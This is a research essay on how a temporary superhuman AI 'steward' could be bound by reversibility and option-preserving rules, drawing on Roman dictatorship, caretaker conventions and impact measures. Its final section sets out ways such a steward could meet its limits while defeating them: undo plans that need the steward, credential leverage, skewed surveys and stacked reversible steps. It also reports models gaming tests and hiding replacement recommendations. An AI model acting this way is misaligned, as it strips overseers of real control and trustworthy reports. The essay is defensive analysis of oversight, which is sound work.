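The world can't be returned exactly to an earlier state, which would restore every option people had then, so drafters would have to name the features that must be recoverable. Some options can then be lost even if every named feature is restored.

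Suppose a valley is farmland when the mandate begins. People could keep the farms, turn the forest above them into a reserve, or flood the valley for a reservoir. During the term, a landslide will destroy the forest unless somebody prevents it, and a neighboring country will offer a railway link unless somebody puts it off. Without a steward, people would therefore choose among farms, a reservoir and a railway. The farms are worth 5 points, the reserve 4, the reservoir 6 and the railway 7, and a set of options is worth as much as the best one in it.

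| What the steward leaves | Return | Earlier options | No-steward options | Equal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the farms | met | broken | broken | broken |
| Farms, reserve, reservoir | met | met | broken | met |
| Farms, reservoir, railway | met | broken | met | met |
| Only a new city, worth 9 | broken | broken | broken | met |

A steward that never touched the valley would leave the farms, the reservoir and the railway available, but it would still break the earlier-options rule because of a landslide it did not cause. The steward that built the city meets the equal-value rule even though it has left people no choice.

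That last result comes from valuing a set by its best option, which ignores uncertainty about what people will want. Suppose people are equally likely to want either of two options, and the one they want will be worth 10 and the other nothing. Accounting for that uncertainty, keeping both is worth 10, keeping one is worth 5 on average, and replacing both with something reliably worth 7 breaks the rule. Valuing sets this way protects choice better, but only if whoever does the valuing recognizes the uncertainty. A steward convinced it knew what people would want would see little value in letting them choose.

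### Births, discoveries, diseases and new institutions

About 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die, so a ten-year term would end with more than a billion people who were not alive when it began. Read literally, the return rule would require a way back to a world without them. It seems better to count every death the steward causes as a loss and to ignore which people come into existence. Drafters could instead describe the earlier world in general terms, such as its population and laws, but a steward could then kill a thousand villagers as long as a thousand other people were born. The no-steward rule especially needs to ignore which people come into existence. Almost any policy, even a change to train timetables, affects when couples meet and conceive, so within a few years most newborns would be different people from those who would otherwise have existed, and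 the steward would have closed off the futures containing those others.

People born during the steward's term will later be the ones choosing among the options it preserved. MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that a future dictatorship might not need to repress anyone, because it could design its population to endorse it. A steward could similarly keep every option legally available while shaping children's values so that they would never choose those options as voters. MacAskill rejects defining lock-in as the impossibility of leaving for a similar reason, because that definition excludes societies whose rulers could change course but won't. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power would reflect the loss caused by shaping values, since it depends on how people actually behave. But it might also reflect the effects of ordinary schooling, so a mandate would probably do better to bar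 the steward from shaping values at all.

Publishing a dual-use technology lets people make the medicine or the weapon, but they can no longer live in a world where nobody knows how. The return rule therefore forbids publication. The earlier-options rule forbids it only if the drafters counted ignorance as an option. Under the no-steward rule, it depends on whether somebody else would have made the discovery. If human researchers would have published it in year seven, a steward that published it in year two has closed no options by year ten, even though the world has lived with the weapon for five extra years. The equal-value rule requires somebody to weigh the patients saved against the chance of mass murder.

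Eradicating a disease is an easier moral case, but most of the rules handle it badly. Under the return and earlier-options rules, a steward that ended malaria would have to keep living parasites in a freezer so that people could bring the disease back. Smallpox shows that this is possible but risky. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after catching it in a building where researchers worked with the virus. The no-steward rule would also require keeping the parasites, unless people would have ended malaria by themselves. The equal-value rule would not require keeping them, but it would also let a steward wipe out a harmless beetle that nobody valued.

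New institutions raise the later-writer problem. Suppose a group of fishing towns sets up a joint pension fund in the third year, and by the tenth nobody can dissolve it without ruining thousands of pensioners. The steward would then be in breach of the return rule because of something the towns did, so it would have the same reason to interfere as the gridworld agent that removed the sushi. The rule could exempt options that people close by their own free decision, but somebody would then have to judge whether a decision was free when a superhuman adviser had recommended it.

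The earlier-options rule handles these cases best if drafters apply it to a list of broadly described options, such as human courts or a living language, and exempt changes that people freely made or that the steward did not cause. The no-steward rule fits better in principle, but nobody can observe what the world would have been like without the steward, and the steward would probably be the best at estimating it.

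### The objection from dangerous options

One objection to requiring that earlier options can be restored is that some of them are terrible, and a steward may get the job because of those terrible options.

1. The pre-mandate option set contains every future people could have brought about, including a nuclear war and an engineered pandemic.
2. The steward must keep the whole set restorable.
3. Preventing a catastrophe for good means making it something people can no longer bring about.
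4. People may appoint a steward to do exactly that.
5. A steward that does its job therefore breaks the rule, and a steward that keeps the rule fails at its job.

One response is to count only futures that people could choose collectively, for example through a legislature. This excludes a pandemic started by a small group but still includes a nuclear war, which a legislature can start.

Another approach is to have the steward guard against catastrophes during its term without permanently closing the options that could cause them. This loses most of the benefit of closing them permanently. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year, and the steward can cut it to 0.05 percent. Over a century, the total risk is about 39 percent with no steward, about 37 percent if a steward holds the risk down for ten years and it then returns to its old level, and about 5 percent if the reduction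 is permanent. A temporary guard helps much more if people use the ten years to make themselves safer, but then it is people who close the dangerous options, rather than the steward.

The objection works better against a requirement to keep the *whole* set of options. If people keep the option of destroying civilization, they may use it and lose every other option, so nobody can keep the whole set safe. The natural reply is that the mandate should list the options the steward may close and protect the rest. For example, a clause might allow the steward to make it impossible to build pathogens above a stated lethality outside a few licensed laboratories.

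This reply works, but it requires the drafters to foresee the danger. If a new kind of weapon appears in the fourth year, the steward must ask for an amendment, perhaps on evidence that only it understands. A broad clause about "threats to civilization" avoids the delay by letting the steward decide what counts as a threat, which largely defeats the purpose of having a list. Even a precise clause can remove harmless options, because stopping a dangerous pathogen could mean watching every laboratory that makes vaccines.

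The list also settles disputes for people who had no say in it. A country might regard its nuclear arsenal as its only protection against a stronger neighbor, while the neighbor regards it as a catastrophic threat. Once the steward has closed that option, a later legislature can't reopen it by amending the list. Keeping most dangerous options closed also requires continuing enforcement, because people who know how to make a weapon can make it again unless something stops them. Either people can shut the enforcement system down, which would reopen the option, or the steward has left behind the kind of permanent enforcement that its term limit was supposed to rule out.

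A reasonable compromise is to let the steward close listed options in ways that people can later undo, and to require a separate vote before it makes any closure permanent. Leaving the decision with people in this way means accepting some continuing risk of catastrophe.

### The Roman dictator

Older rules for temporary rulers protect a constitution, which is much narrower than a set of futures. The usual model is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. Rost gives the familiar account that a dictator took full power in an emergency for at most six months and had a duty to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in 16 days and resigned at once.

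According to van den Berge (2024), in *Aims and Methods of Legal History*, both limits were looser than this. Of 94 recorded dictators, six seem to have stayed well past six months, and no surviving source reports a dispute about it. The important requirement was to leave once the job was done. Seven dictators passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government. The idea of a strict legal limit comes in large part from the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, who inferred formal rules from sources that mostly don't mention them.

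Romans expected a dictator to protect the republic, and they relied mainly on *fides publica*, or public trust, to enforce this. It was a moral, religious and legal norm, and in 150 BC a commander faced prosecution for breaching it. No other official could veto a dictator. Even so, van den Berge finds no reported abuse before the first century BC, although the records of the early republic mix history with legend. After 120 years without a dictator, Sulla had himself appointed in 82 BC and used the office against his personal enemies. Julius Caesar eventually held it "for all time". Machiavelli blamed the ambition of the two generals, who could rely on loyal armies, rather than the office. That defense doesn't help much with a steward, because the office had no protection against a holder who no longer cared about the norm.

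### Emergency powers

Modern constitutions that copy the Roman pattern give someone broad powers in a crisis to protect the existing constitution, and legislatures and courts are supposed to enforce its return afterward. The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino call this the "neo-Roman" model. Rost concludes from their work that the model has a design flaw, because its mechanisms for handing over power are stronger than its mechanisms for getting it back.

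Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared during the 1979 Iran hostage crisis for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that decision, as happened in 2019. So the person who uses the powers also declares the emergency, renews it and can veto a vote to end it. A steward's mandate should instead end unless people vote to renew it, and the steward should have no part in starting that vote.

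### Caretaker governments

A caretaker government stays in office around an election, when nobody knows who will govern next or the winners have not yet taken over. It keeps its legal powers but avoids using them in ways that limit its successor's choices. This is probably the existing rule closest to a duty to preserve options.

New Zealand's Cabinet Manual, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, sets out the steps. Ministers should postpone any decision likely to limit the next government's freedom, such as signing a major contract. If they can't postpone it, they should make a temporary arrangement, such as extending a contract for a short period. If that is also impossible, they should act only after consulting other parties to find out whether a majority in parliament supports the decision. They may also need to consult before carrying out an earlier decision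 that would be "difficult or impossible to reverse". Once the winners are known, the outgoing government must follow their advice on urgent and significant matters even if it disagrees. A steward could follow nearly all of these rules in its last year.

Caretaker conventions are weakly enforced, and the prime minister, whose government they restrain, makes the final decision about how they apply. In Australia, *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions* (2024), issued by the prime minister's department, describes the conventions as not legally binding. A minister who has to make a major decision would usually consult the opposition but doesn't need its agreement. The guidance also suggests that contracts that can't wait should include a clause letting the next government terminate them, a practice that would suit a steward well.

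The restraint also starts late. PM&C states that government business continues as usual until the lower house is dissolved, and DPMC's *Government Decisions and Actions in the Pre-election Period* (2026) confirms that New Zealand's government keeps full power to govern until election day. The government of the Australian state of Victoria used this gap in 2014. According to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *East West Link Project* (2015), it signed a contract for a road across Melbourne before the caretaker period began, just after the opposition had indicated that it would not go ahead with the road. It also agreed to pay the builders extra compensation if a pending court case overturned the planning approval. The opposition won and canceled the project. The project cost the state more than A$1.1 billion, including about A$642 million for the settlement, of which perhaps A$320 million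 could be recovered by reselling property.

The new government could still choose not to build the road, but doing so cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, even though nobody had broken the convention. A duty to preserve options therefore needs a limit on what it costs to use each one, and a period of restraint that starts well before the steward has reason to hurry.

Israel's rule of restraint for caretaker governments has a different weakness, which is that it does not forbid them to start a war. *Israel's caretaker government can go to war with Iran despite legal constraints* (Zimuky and Eichner, 2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop an outgoing government from leaving its successor in an irreversible situation. The rule has outside enforcers, since the attorney general issues guidelines and the Supreme Court has upheld the principle. But *Caretaker role could limit Netanyahu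 but not rule out war with Iran* (Bayer, 2026) quotes a researcher who calls security the clearest exception to the duty of restraint. An appointment meets more legal resistance than a war, even though it is fairly easy to reverse.

A caretaker period can also have no fixed end. After New Zealand voted on November 7, 2026, the existing government stayed on as caretaker until a new one could form (The Straits Times, *What happens next after New Zealand’s vote?*, 2026). Four weeks later the parties were only beginning to negotiate, and Neville's *Wtf is going on and other burning post-election questions, answered* (2026) noted that they had no deadline. A steward's mandate would need to name who takes over if people can't agree on a successor, because otherwise the steward might stay.

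### Occupying powers

An army that occupies foreign territory has temporary authority over people who never agreed to it. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, it must respect the laws already in force "unless absolutely prevented". It may use public land, forests and buildings and take the income from them, but it must preserve their capital value. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids it to move its own civilians into the territory, which protects the make-up of the population. A similar property rule for an AI steward would let it harvest a country's forests but not use them up.

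Occupation law lets an occupier close off a few earlier options. The occupier may repeal criminal laws that threaten its security or prevent it from applying the Fourth Geneva Convention. The Allies went much further in Germany after 1945 when they abolished Nazi laws and institutions, and few people now wish they had preserved these so that a later German government could restore them.

No standing body enforces these duties. Other states can apply pressure, and courts can rule, usually long afterward. The International Court of Justice found Israel's settlements in occupied Palestinian territory unlawful in 2004 and again in 2024, by which time hundreds of thousands of settlers lived there. In Iraq, the US-led occupation authority dissolved the army in May 2003. When it transferred power to an Iraqi government 13 months later, that government had the legal authority to command an army but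 had to build most of one from scratch.

### When the overseers can't keep up

Rost identifies three conditions that restrained Roman dictators: their advantage over everybody else was limited, they belonged to a community that expected them to give power back, and they faced credible consequences if they didn't. Each condition depends on overseers who can watch the ruler, judge its conduct and punish it, so a ruler far more capable than its overseers weakens all three. Van den Berge's corrections strengthen this argument, because custom restrained the dictators more than a strict legal term did. Drafters could copy a legal term into a steward's mandate, but it is unclear what would give custom the same hold over a machine.

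Rost argues that with a superintelligent ruler, transparency, the duty to answer questions and the threat of sanctions all fail together, because each relies on the overseers' ability to assess performance. A central bank, by contrast, can be obscure about its reasoning and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. In Victoria, auditors could at least read the road contract and explain what was wrong with it, though only after the state had paid. They couldn't see the contractors' accounts, because the contractors refused and the law gave the auditors no clear power to insist. A legislature examining a steward's last year in office would be in a much worse position than those auditors.

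Rost still classes the failure to keep such a system correctable as one that technical progress might fix. A steward that values its limits could accept them even if it is able to overcome them, but making sure it values them is the alignment problem again. Engineers could build limits that no amount of intelligence can get around, but nobody has demonstrated any for a system that capable. The steward might also conclude for itself that keeping people's trust helps it govern well, but people would then be relying on it to keep thinking so.

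Rost also requires that the people overriding such a system be able to do so with the abilities they have. The same condition could determine which options go on the protected list. A legislature can't check a steward's forecast that human courts could be restored within four years. If the courts stay open instead, they don't need restoring, and the legislature can check whether one in each district heard cases this week.

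## Why reversibility has no agreed measure for a whole civilization

A reversibility budget adds up losses from very different acts, so it needs a common measure of permanent loss. A legislature can check whether a court heard cases this week, but it can't learn from that whether closing the court would be a bigger permanent loss than draining a wetland. Sunstein wrote in 2010 that the idea of irreversibility "remains poorly defined". Research on AI agents has since produced exact formulas, but they only work once somebody has listed the possible states of the world. Five separate arguments suggest that nobody could make such a list for a civilization in a way everyone would accept.

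### The score depends on how the world is divided

Suppose people could bring about ten possible futures, and an act makes one of them unreachable. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues average equally over all states, gives the act a score of 10 percent. Now suppose somebody describes the unreachable future in more detail and splits it into 91 variants, perhaps because the capital could be in any of 91 towns. The same act now makes 91 of 100 futures unreachable and scores 91 percent, although only the description has changed.

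Heitzig and Potham's proposed measure of people's power has the same problem. If we ignore discounting, somebody who can choose freely among ten futures has $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits of power, and closing one of them removes 0.15 bits. With the longer list of 100 futures, the same act leaves nine and reduces the person's power from 6.64 bits to 3.17, a loss about 23 times as large. Heitzig and Potham warn that choices about the level of detail and the set of goals could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models.

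Weights can fix the example. If each of the 91 variants gets a weight of 1/910 and each of the other nine futures gets 1/10, the score is 10 percent again. But this assumes that the original ten futures deserved equal weight. If the closed one was the only future in which a people kept its language, and the other nine differed only in their tax rates, 10 percent looks much too low. Somebody has to make a value judgment about how much each difference matters.

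Refusing to make such judgments doesn't help. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, reviews how economists measure the freedom that a set of options gives a person, and works through a theorem by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu. It makes three assumptions:

- Every set with just one option offers the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

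The only ranking that satisfies all three assumptions counts the options. Foster shows that the assumption about single options is mainly responsible for this result, because weakening the other two still permits little except counting up to some limit. Anyone who treats all options alike therefore has to count them, and the count depends on what is listed as an option.

A better reply is that some lists are more natural than others, and that splitting a future by the location of its capital is artificial. Most people would agree about the capital, but a general rule is hard to write. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, met this problem while looking for ways to stop a powerful AI from changing the world much. They describe a concept that means "nothing happens" if an AI is off and "a nuclear war starts" if it is on. An AI that learned what "low impact"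 means only from cases where the AI was off could learn this concept instead, and they found no easy way to rule it out in general.

Physics doesn't provide the right categories either. Naiff and Goel recount a thought experiment in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human being would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

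*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* gives precise definitions, but somebody still has to supply the states and the possible actions before anyone can apply them. Even for software tools, Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels disagreed with labels based on the tools' built-in annotations in 118 of 481 cases.

### Small acts change everything later

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which an AI is on with the world in which it is off. Everything the AI does or fails to do moves some particles, and the differences grow over time. Every act, even making breakfast, therefore counts as irreversible if the description of the world tracks every particle.

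An agent penalized for its impact would struggle to function under such a description. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, where tiny disturbances grow into large ones, all of its actions look drastic. A strong penalty makes the agent do nothing, while a penalty weak enough to let it act may fail to distinguish a harmless change in the weather from serious damage. The problem becomes more obvious as the agent gets better at predicting the details, so it would be especially troublesome for a superhuman steward.

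The usual remedy is a coarser description. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest choosing millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these measurements match. One version of the AI's impact is then

$$R = \max_{V}\big|P(V \mid \text{on}) - P(V \mid \text{off})\big|$$

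where $V$ is one complete set of readings and $P$ is its probability with the AI on or off. The hope is that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of the readings.

Lindner and colleagues note that coarse measurements, such as the weather, can still be chaotic. They can also miss what matters. Armstrong and Levinstein consider measuring an AI's impact by how much evidence a future observer would need to notice that it had ever been on. By this standard, someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace had a very low impact, and a steward's killing of that person might not register either.

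Comparing probabilities instead of outcomes handles chaos much better. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter picks Alice over Bob, partly because of eating apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They argue that this shouldn't count as a high impact, because many minor things could have swung the result. If Alice had a 50 percent chance of winning with either breakfast, the difference in probability is zero. Naiff and Goel would also count only predictable effects. Lindner and colleagues favor averaging over every disturbance the agent didn't cause, though in 2021 they knew of no concrete method for doing so.

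This mostly keeps ordinary acts from counting as major, but it makes the score depend on who makes the prediction. If a steward can foresee that the apricots will decide the election, serving them is a major act for the steward and a trivial one for a human cook. That is probably the right way to score the steward, but its overseers couldn't foresee the effect and would calculate a score near zero.

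The method also suits an AI with a small job. Armstrong and Levinstein want one that makes a few more paperclips and leaves everything else alone, whereas a steward has a mandate to change things. They suggest a way to exempt the intended result. If an AI's stock tip makes its owners rich, they would compare the resulting world with one in which a random tip made the owners rich. Likewise, people could compare a world in which the steward ended malaria with one in which they ended it themselves. But Armstrong and Levinstein want the result to be reasonably likely without the AI, and people might well appoint a steward for problems they had little chance of solving themselves.

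### Future technology changes what people can undo

Reachability depends on the best available course of action, so it can rise whenever somebody learns to do something new. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. An observer who watched only a kintsugi master would see broken pots become whole, and might conclude that time runs in that direction.

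Suppose that in its first year a steward freezes some cells from a species of river fish, then builds a dam that wipes the species out. Nobody can yet grow a fish from the cells, so the loss looks permanent. It becomes much smaller if the steward works out how to do so in year six, but not if it spends those years on something else. People therefore can't calculate in year one how irreversible the dam is just by studying it, because that depends partly on what the steward later chooses to invent.

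New technology can also make an old loss bigger. When workers dug up the Roman town of Herculaneum in the eighteenth century, they mistook some of its charred scrolls for charcoal and threw them away. Researchers have since used X-ray scans to read parts of surviving unopened scrolls, so the discarded ones now look like a serious loss.

People could judge every act by the technology available that day, and restore part of the deduction from the budget if a repair later works. This rule will overstate many losses if technology is advancing quickly, and it would have missed the scrolls altogether. Using a forecast of future technology avoids both mistakes in principle, but the steward may be the only one able to make a good forecast. Both conventions produce a number, so this argument shows only that a score must be given with a date and a list of available tools.

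### People do not share one set of options

An act can open options for some people and close them for others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied a simple version of this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their gridworlds, an AI assistant helps one simulated person, the user, while a bystander tries to get around the same five-by-five board. They measured how much the bystander's next three moves influenced what happened, and compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random. They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 layouts each.

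The trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 percent of layouts, depending on its abilities and its objective. Both extremes came from an assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It reduced the bystander's influence in 96 percent of layouts when trained to infer the user's goal and help with it, and in 27 percent when trained to increase the user's general influence over the board. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring version treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise.

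Yang and colleagues argue that reachability measures can miss this kind of loss. A square may still be reachable in the world as a whole even though the bystander can no longer choose to go there. They also trained an assistant to increase both people's influence, weighted equally. The bystander gained influence in about half of the layouts where the earlier assistant had reduced it, but the user did worse. They found no ground truth about whom to favor.

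Even the sign of an act's effect can depend on how people add up one another's options. Suppose a dam cuts an upstream farmer's options from eight to four and raises a downstream farmer's from eight to 32. In bits, the upstream farmer goes from 3 to 2 and the downstream farmer from 3 to 5. Heitzig and Potham combine the power $I_h$ of each person $h$ as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power.

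| Way of adding up | Before the dam | After the dam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of options | 16 | 36 | gain |
| Total bits | 6 | 7 | gain |
| Heitzig and Potham, $\xi = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.56 | gain |
| Heitzig and Potham, $\xi = 1$ | 2.00 | 1.83 | loss |

The choice of $\xi$ has large consequences. If everyone in a group has two options and $\xi$ is 1, no gain to one person can make up for taking away another's last choice. If $\xi$ is 10, no gains to 1,023 people can, and if it is about 30, even gains to a billion people can't. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it as a way to protect minimal individual rights. That is a reasonable moral position, but people can reject it without making a mathematical mistake.

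A population's options are also not the sum of its members' options. Each of two towns may be able to take a river's whole flow if the other takes none, but they can't both do it. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could measure the collective power of every possible group, but just 50 people can form more than a quadrillion groups.

Counting only what a legislature can bring about gives a single set of options and works fairly well for courts and taxes, but it can miss what particular groups lose. A legislature could keep every power it had while a fishing community lost its only harbor. A separate score for each affected group would show that loss, and voters could then decide how to balance the scores, but there would no longer be a single number for the whole civilization.

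### Some losses have no common unit

Sunstein connects the loss of unique things with incommensurability, which means that two goods have no common scale. A well-known philosophical argument for incommensurability uses a hard choice. Suppose a steward can build either a road that would destroy a medieval town or one that would destroy the last home of a rare orchid. Many people would say that neither loss is greater. But if the losses were exactly equal, adding one broken window in a neighboring town to the first loss should make the orchid road the better choice, and few people would accept that. So the losses apparently aren't equal either, and there may be no scale that measures both.

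A skeptic can answer that people can't judge such losses precisely enough to detect a difference as small as the value of a window. A common scale might still exist, even if people can read it only roughly. A budget could then give each loss a range and count the highest value in that range.

Another answer is that governments make these choices all the time and each choice implies a relative value for the losses, but those values often contradict one another from one decision to the next. A legislature can also vote between the town and the orchid without knowing which loss is larger. Incommensurability is probably the least conclusive of the five arguments, because a rough scale is hard to tell from no scale in practice.

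### Comparing acts without a complete measure

A complete measure gives every possible act a score, so that people can rank any two acts and add up the scores of any number of them. A legislature could calculate such scores once it had fixed the list of futures, the weights, the date, the people who count and the exchange rates between losses. But the five arguments show that the facts alone don't determine these choices, so the legislature couldn't prove to somebody who disagreed that its score was the correct one.

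Some acts can still be usefully compared. If one act closes every option that another closes and at least one more, it closes more, however the options are weighted. For example, automating every court in a country closes more than automating the courts of one district. The comparison holds even if one closed future is split into 91 variants, but not if a closer look reveals an option that only the smaller act closes.

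Such comparisons leave some pairs of sets unranked, and the share depends on how much people agree. Five options can form 465 pairs of different sets. If people agree on how to rank the options, Foster reports that a rule comparing both the number of options and the best option leaves about 10 percent of pairs unranked. A stricter rule from the economist Amartya Sen, which compares the best option with the best, the second-best with the second-best and so on, leaves about 15 percent unranked. If people agree on nothing, they can rank two sets only when one contains the other, which leaves 61 percent of pairs unranked with five options and 89 percent with ten.

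People who partly agree can rank single options differently and still agree that one set of options is better than another. Foster describes a moviegoer who wants dancing on some nights and fighting on others. Four movies range from nearly all dancing to nearly all fighting, and the two moods rank them in opposite orders, so no movie is better than another in both moods. But a choice between the two extreme movies is better than a choice between the two in the middle, because it includes the favorite for either mood. Similarly, two political parties that rank policies in opposite orders might still agree that a steward should preserve each party's favorite policy instead of two compromises that neither wants.

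A ranking with gaps can't support a reversibility budget, because a budget caps a total and such a ranking doesn't provide one. It can support a simpler rule that when there are several ways to do a job about equally well, the steward must not choose one that clearly closes off more future options than another. This comparison works best between versions of the same project, such as a trial in one district and a change across the country, and many of a steward's choices would be of this kind. Choices between things as different as a gene drive and a dual-use technology would usually go to the legislature.

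### Protected lists, multiple limits and learned scores

A short list of protected capacities avoids several of the problems with a single score. The list might include removing any official by vote, growing enough food without the steward's systems, and teaching children in their parents' language. This follows Sen's capability approach, which focuses on what people are really free to do and be. Each item needs only a yes or a no, so the result doesn't depend on how many variants of a future somebody can describe, and trivial changes such as a different breakfast don't affect it. But Heitzig and Potham note that fundamental capabilities are difficult to list, and anything left off the list gets no protection. The list also can't rank two acts that leave every item intact. It sets a minimum for the steward, but people would still need another way to limit losses above that minimum.

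Several measures could also apply at once, each with its own limit. A steward might have to stay within a worst-case cost of restoration, a maximum loss of power for the least powerful group, and a maximum number of extinctions. A flaw in one measure then matters less if the others don't share it. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on this when they ask for billions of measurements, all of which an AI would have to satisfy together.

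Requiring an act to pass many measures leads to false alarms. If each of 20 independent measures wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless acts, 64 percent of harmless acts will fail at least one. Some limits may also be impossible to meet, as Heitzig and Potham warn about a rule that people's power must never fall below its starting level. A few measures with different weaknesses seem better than a long list.

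Rahaman and colleagues tried to learn a measure from experience instead of defining one by hand. They trained a neural network to give later states higher numbers than earlier ones, using records of an agent moving at random. Changes that happen equally often in both directions should leave the number about the same, while one-way changes should raise it. On a small board with breakable vases, the number stayed level as the agent walked around and jumped by a similar amount each time a vase broke. The network had in effect learned to count broken vases, although nobody had specified that vases mattered. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the number jumped when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

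The method has several weaknesses that would matter for a civilization.

- When the researchers added a clock to the board, the network partly tracked the clock. A society is full of clocks, such as rising populations and growing archives.
- The method needs a world in which some changes tend to run one way. In a simulation of a car rolling between hills without friction, the network learned nothing useful.
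- The result depends on whose behavior the network learns from, as the kintsugi example shows. Averaging over every possible way of behaving would solve this, but Rahaman and colleagues found it infeasible and used random behavior instead. Nobody can run a society at random thousands of times to collect the data.
- Good one-way changes, such as the spread of literacy, would also raise the number.
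- Two states can get the same number even if there is no way to get from one to the other.

A learned score is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much of a budget an act uses, but it might work better as an alarm. If the number of working judges or living languages started moving in only one direction during a steward's term, the score could alert someone to investigate.

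## How a steward could meet the rules and defeat their purpose

People can only enforce limits on things they can check, such as a plan on file or a total in a ledger. The limits are meant to leave people a world they can still change after the steward has gone, which is harder to check. Gaming a rule means satisfying its wording or its measure while defeating its purpose, and researchers call this specification gaming when an AI system does it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that scores well under an evaluation although the developers or users did not intend it.

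Splitting orders and misdeclaring charges are crude ways to game the limits, because an auditor with full records could show that something was wrong. A steward could also defeat the limits in at least six ways while keeping its records and labels accurate.

### An undo that needs the steward

Suppose the rollback plan for the automated courts and police sets a two-year deadline for restoring human courts. The biggest job is converting six million case files into a form human judges can read. The steward's systems convert 40,000 files a day, so they need 150 days. The plan is accurate, and a rehearsal with the steward's help confirms it.

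Then the term ends and the steward leaves. Five hundred clerks who each convert ten files a day need 1,200 working days, or nearly five years, to finish, but the legislature has only four. The police machines also stop taking orders unless the steward renews their security credentials every month. The steward has threatened nobody, but the legislature now has a strong reason to renew the mandate.

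This defeats the requirement for a rollback plan, and the act also uses too little of the reversibility budget.

The best countermeasure is probably for the legislature to choose the rehearsal district by lot on the morning of the rehearsal. An adequate plan already requires the steward to be disconnected during rehearsals. However, a successful rehearsal in one district doesn't show that many districts could manage at once. If one district needs 40 judges, it can borrow them from the 300 still working elsewhere, but 50 districts would need 2,000. Disconnecting the police machines also puts residents at risk, so legislatures would be tempted to keep rehearsals short.

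### Options that cost too much to use

A steward could meet the duty to preserve options by keeping every option legal, even as the options become more expensive. Suppose any town may leave the steward's national power grid. In the first year, leaving costs one town $200 per household, because its old power station still works. By the tenth year the station has closed, its engineers have retired, and leaving costs $12,000 per household. The town still has the legal right to leave, but many of its households can no longer afford to.

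A mandate could cap the cost of using each protected option at a price an outside contractor has agreed to honor. But the cap wouldn't cover benefits people may lose by leaving. If the grid saves each household $3,000 a year, leaving means losing that money, even though the steward has taken nothing away. Counting the lost savings against the steward would penalize it for being useful, but ignoring them could let the option disappear because too few people use it. It may be best to ignore them and pay a few towns to stay off the grid, so that a working alternative survives.

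### When nobody asks for a reversal

Rollback plans and preserved options are useless if nobody wants to use them. A steward could change what people want, or only what they appear to want. For example, 60 of 100 citizens might be satisfied with the automated courts. If the steward surveys all 60 but only 20 of the 40 dissatisfied citizens, it can report 75 percent approval without falsifying any answers.

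Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues included small versions of this problem in two of their eight tests of AI models. In one, a customer service model had to give every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measured whether it withheld the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. In the other, the model sorted a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore. In one message, a colleague recommended replacing the email assistant with a better one. The researchers compared how often the model hid that message with how often it hid a similar recommendation to replace a different assistant. Every frontier model tested gamed the rules at least some of the time in most of the eight settings, although these two were not among the settings with the highest average rates.

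Real changes in what people want are harder to deal with. People who get a verdict from an automated court in an afternoon may stop missing juries, even though nobody has deceived them. A mandate could make each major change lapse unless people vote to keep it in a vote run by an independent body. It could also exempt some regions from the change for comparison. But suppose 70 percent of people with automated courts want to keep them, and only 30 percent of people in the comparison regions want them. Manipulation could explain the gap, but so could people learning from experience that the courts are good.

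### Reversible steps that add up

Suppose a steward makes 20 changes to a country's infrastructure, and undoing any one of them would take the same 500 specialists a year. Every rollback plan is correct, but the legislature has four years, so it can undo only four of the changes. If the reversibility budget doesn't count acts that people can fully undo, the steward can make all 20 changes without using any of it. The last-step baseline in the gridworld experiments has a related flaw, because it measures each step against a default that already includes the steps before it.

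Coding agents provide a partial analogy. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks with two sets of tests. The agents could see the tests that checked each feature separately, such as joining or grouping tables in a database. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as the written specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap tended to grow with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. However, the gap reflects honest design failures as well as cheating.

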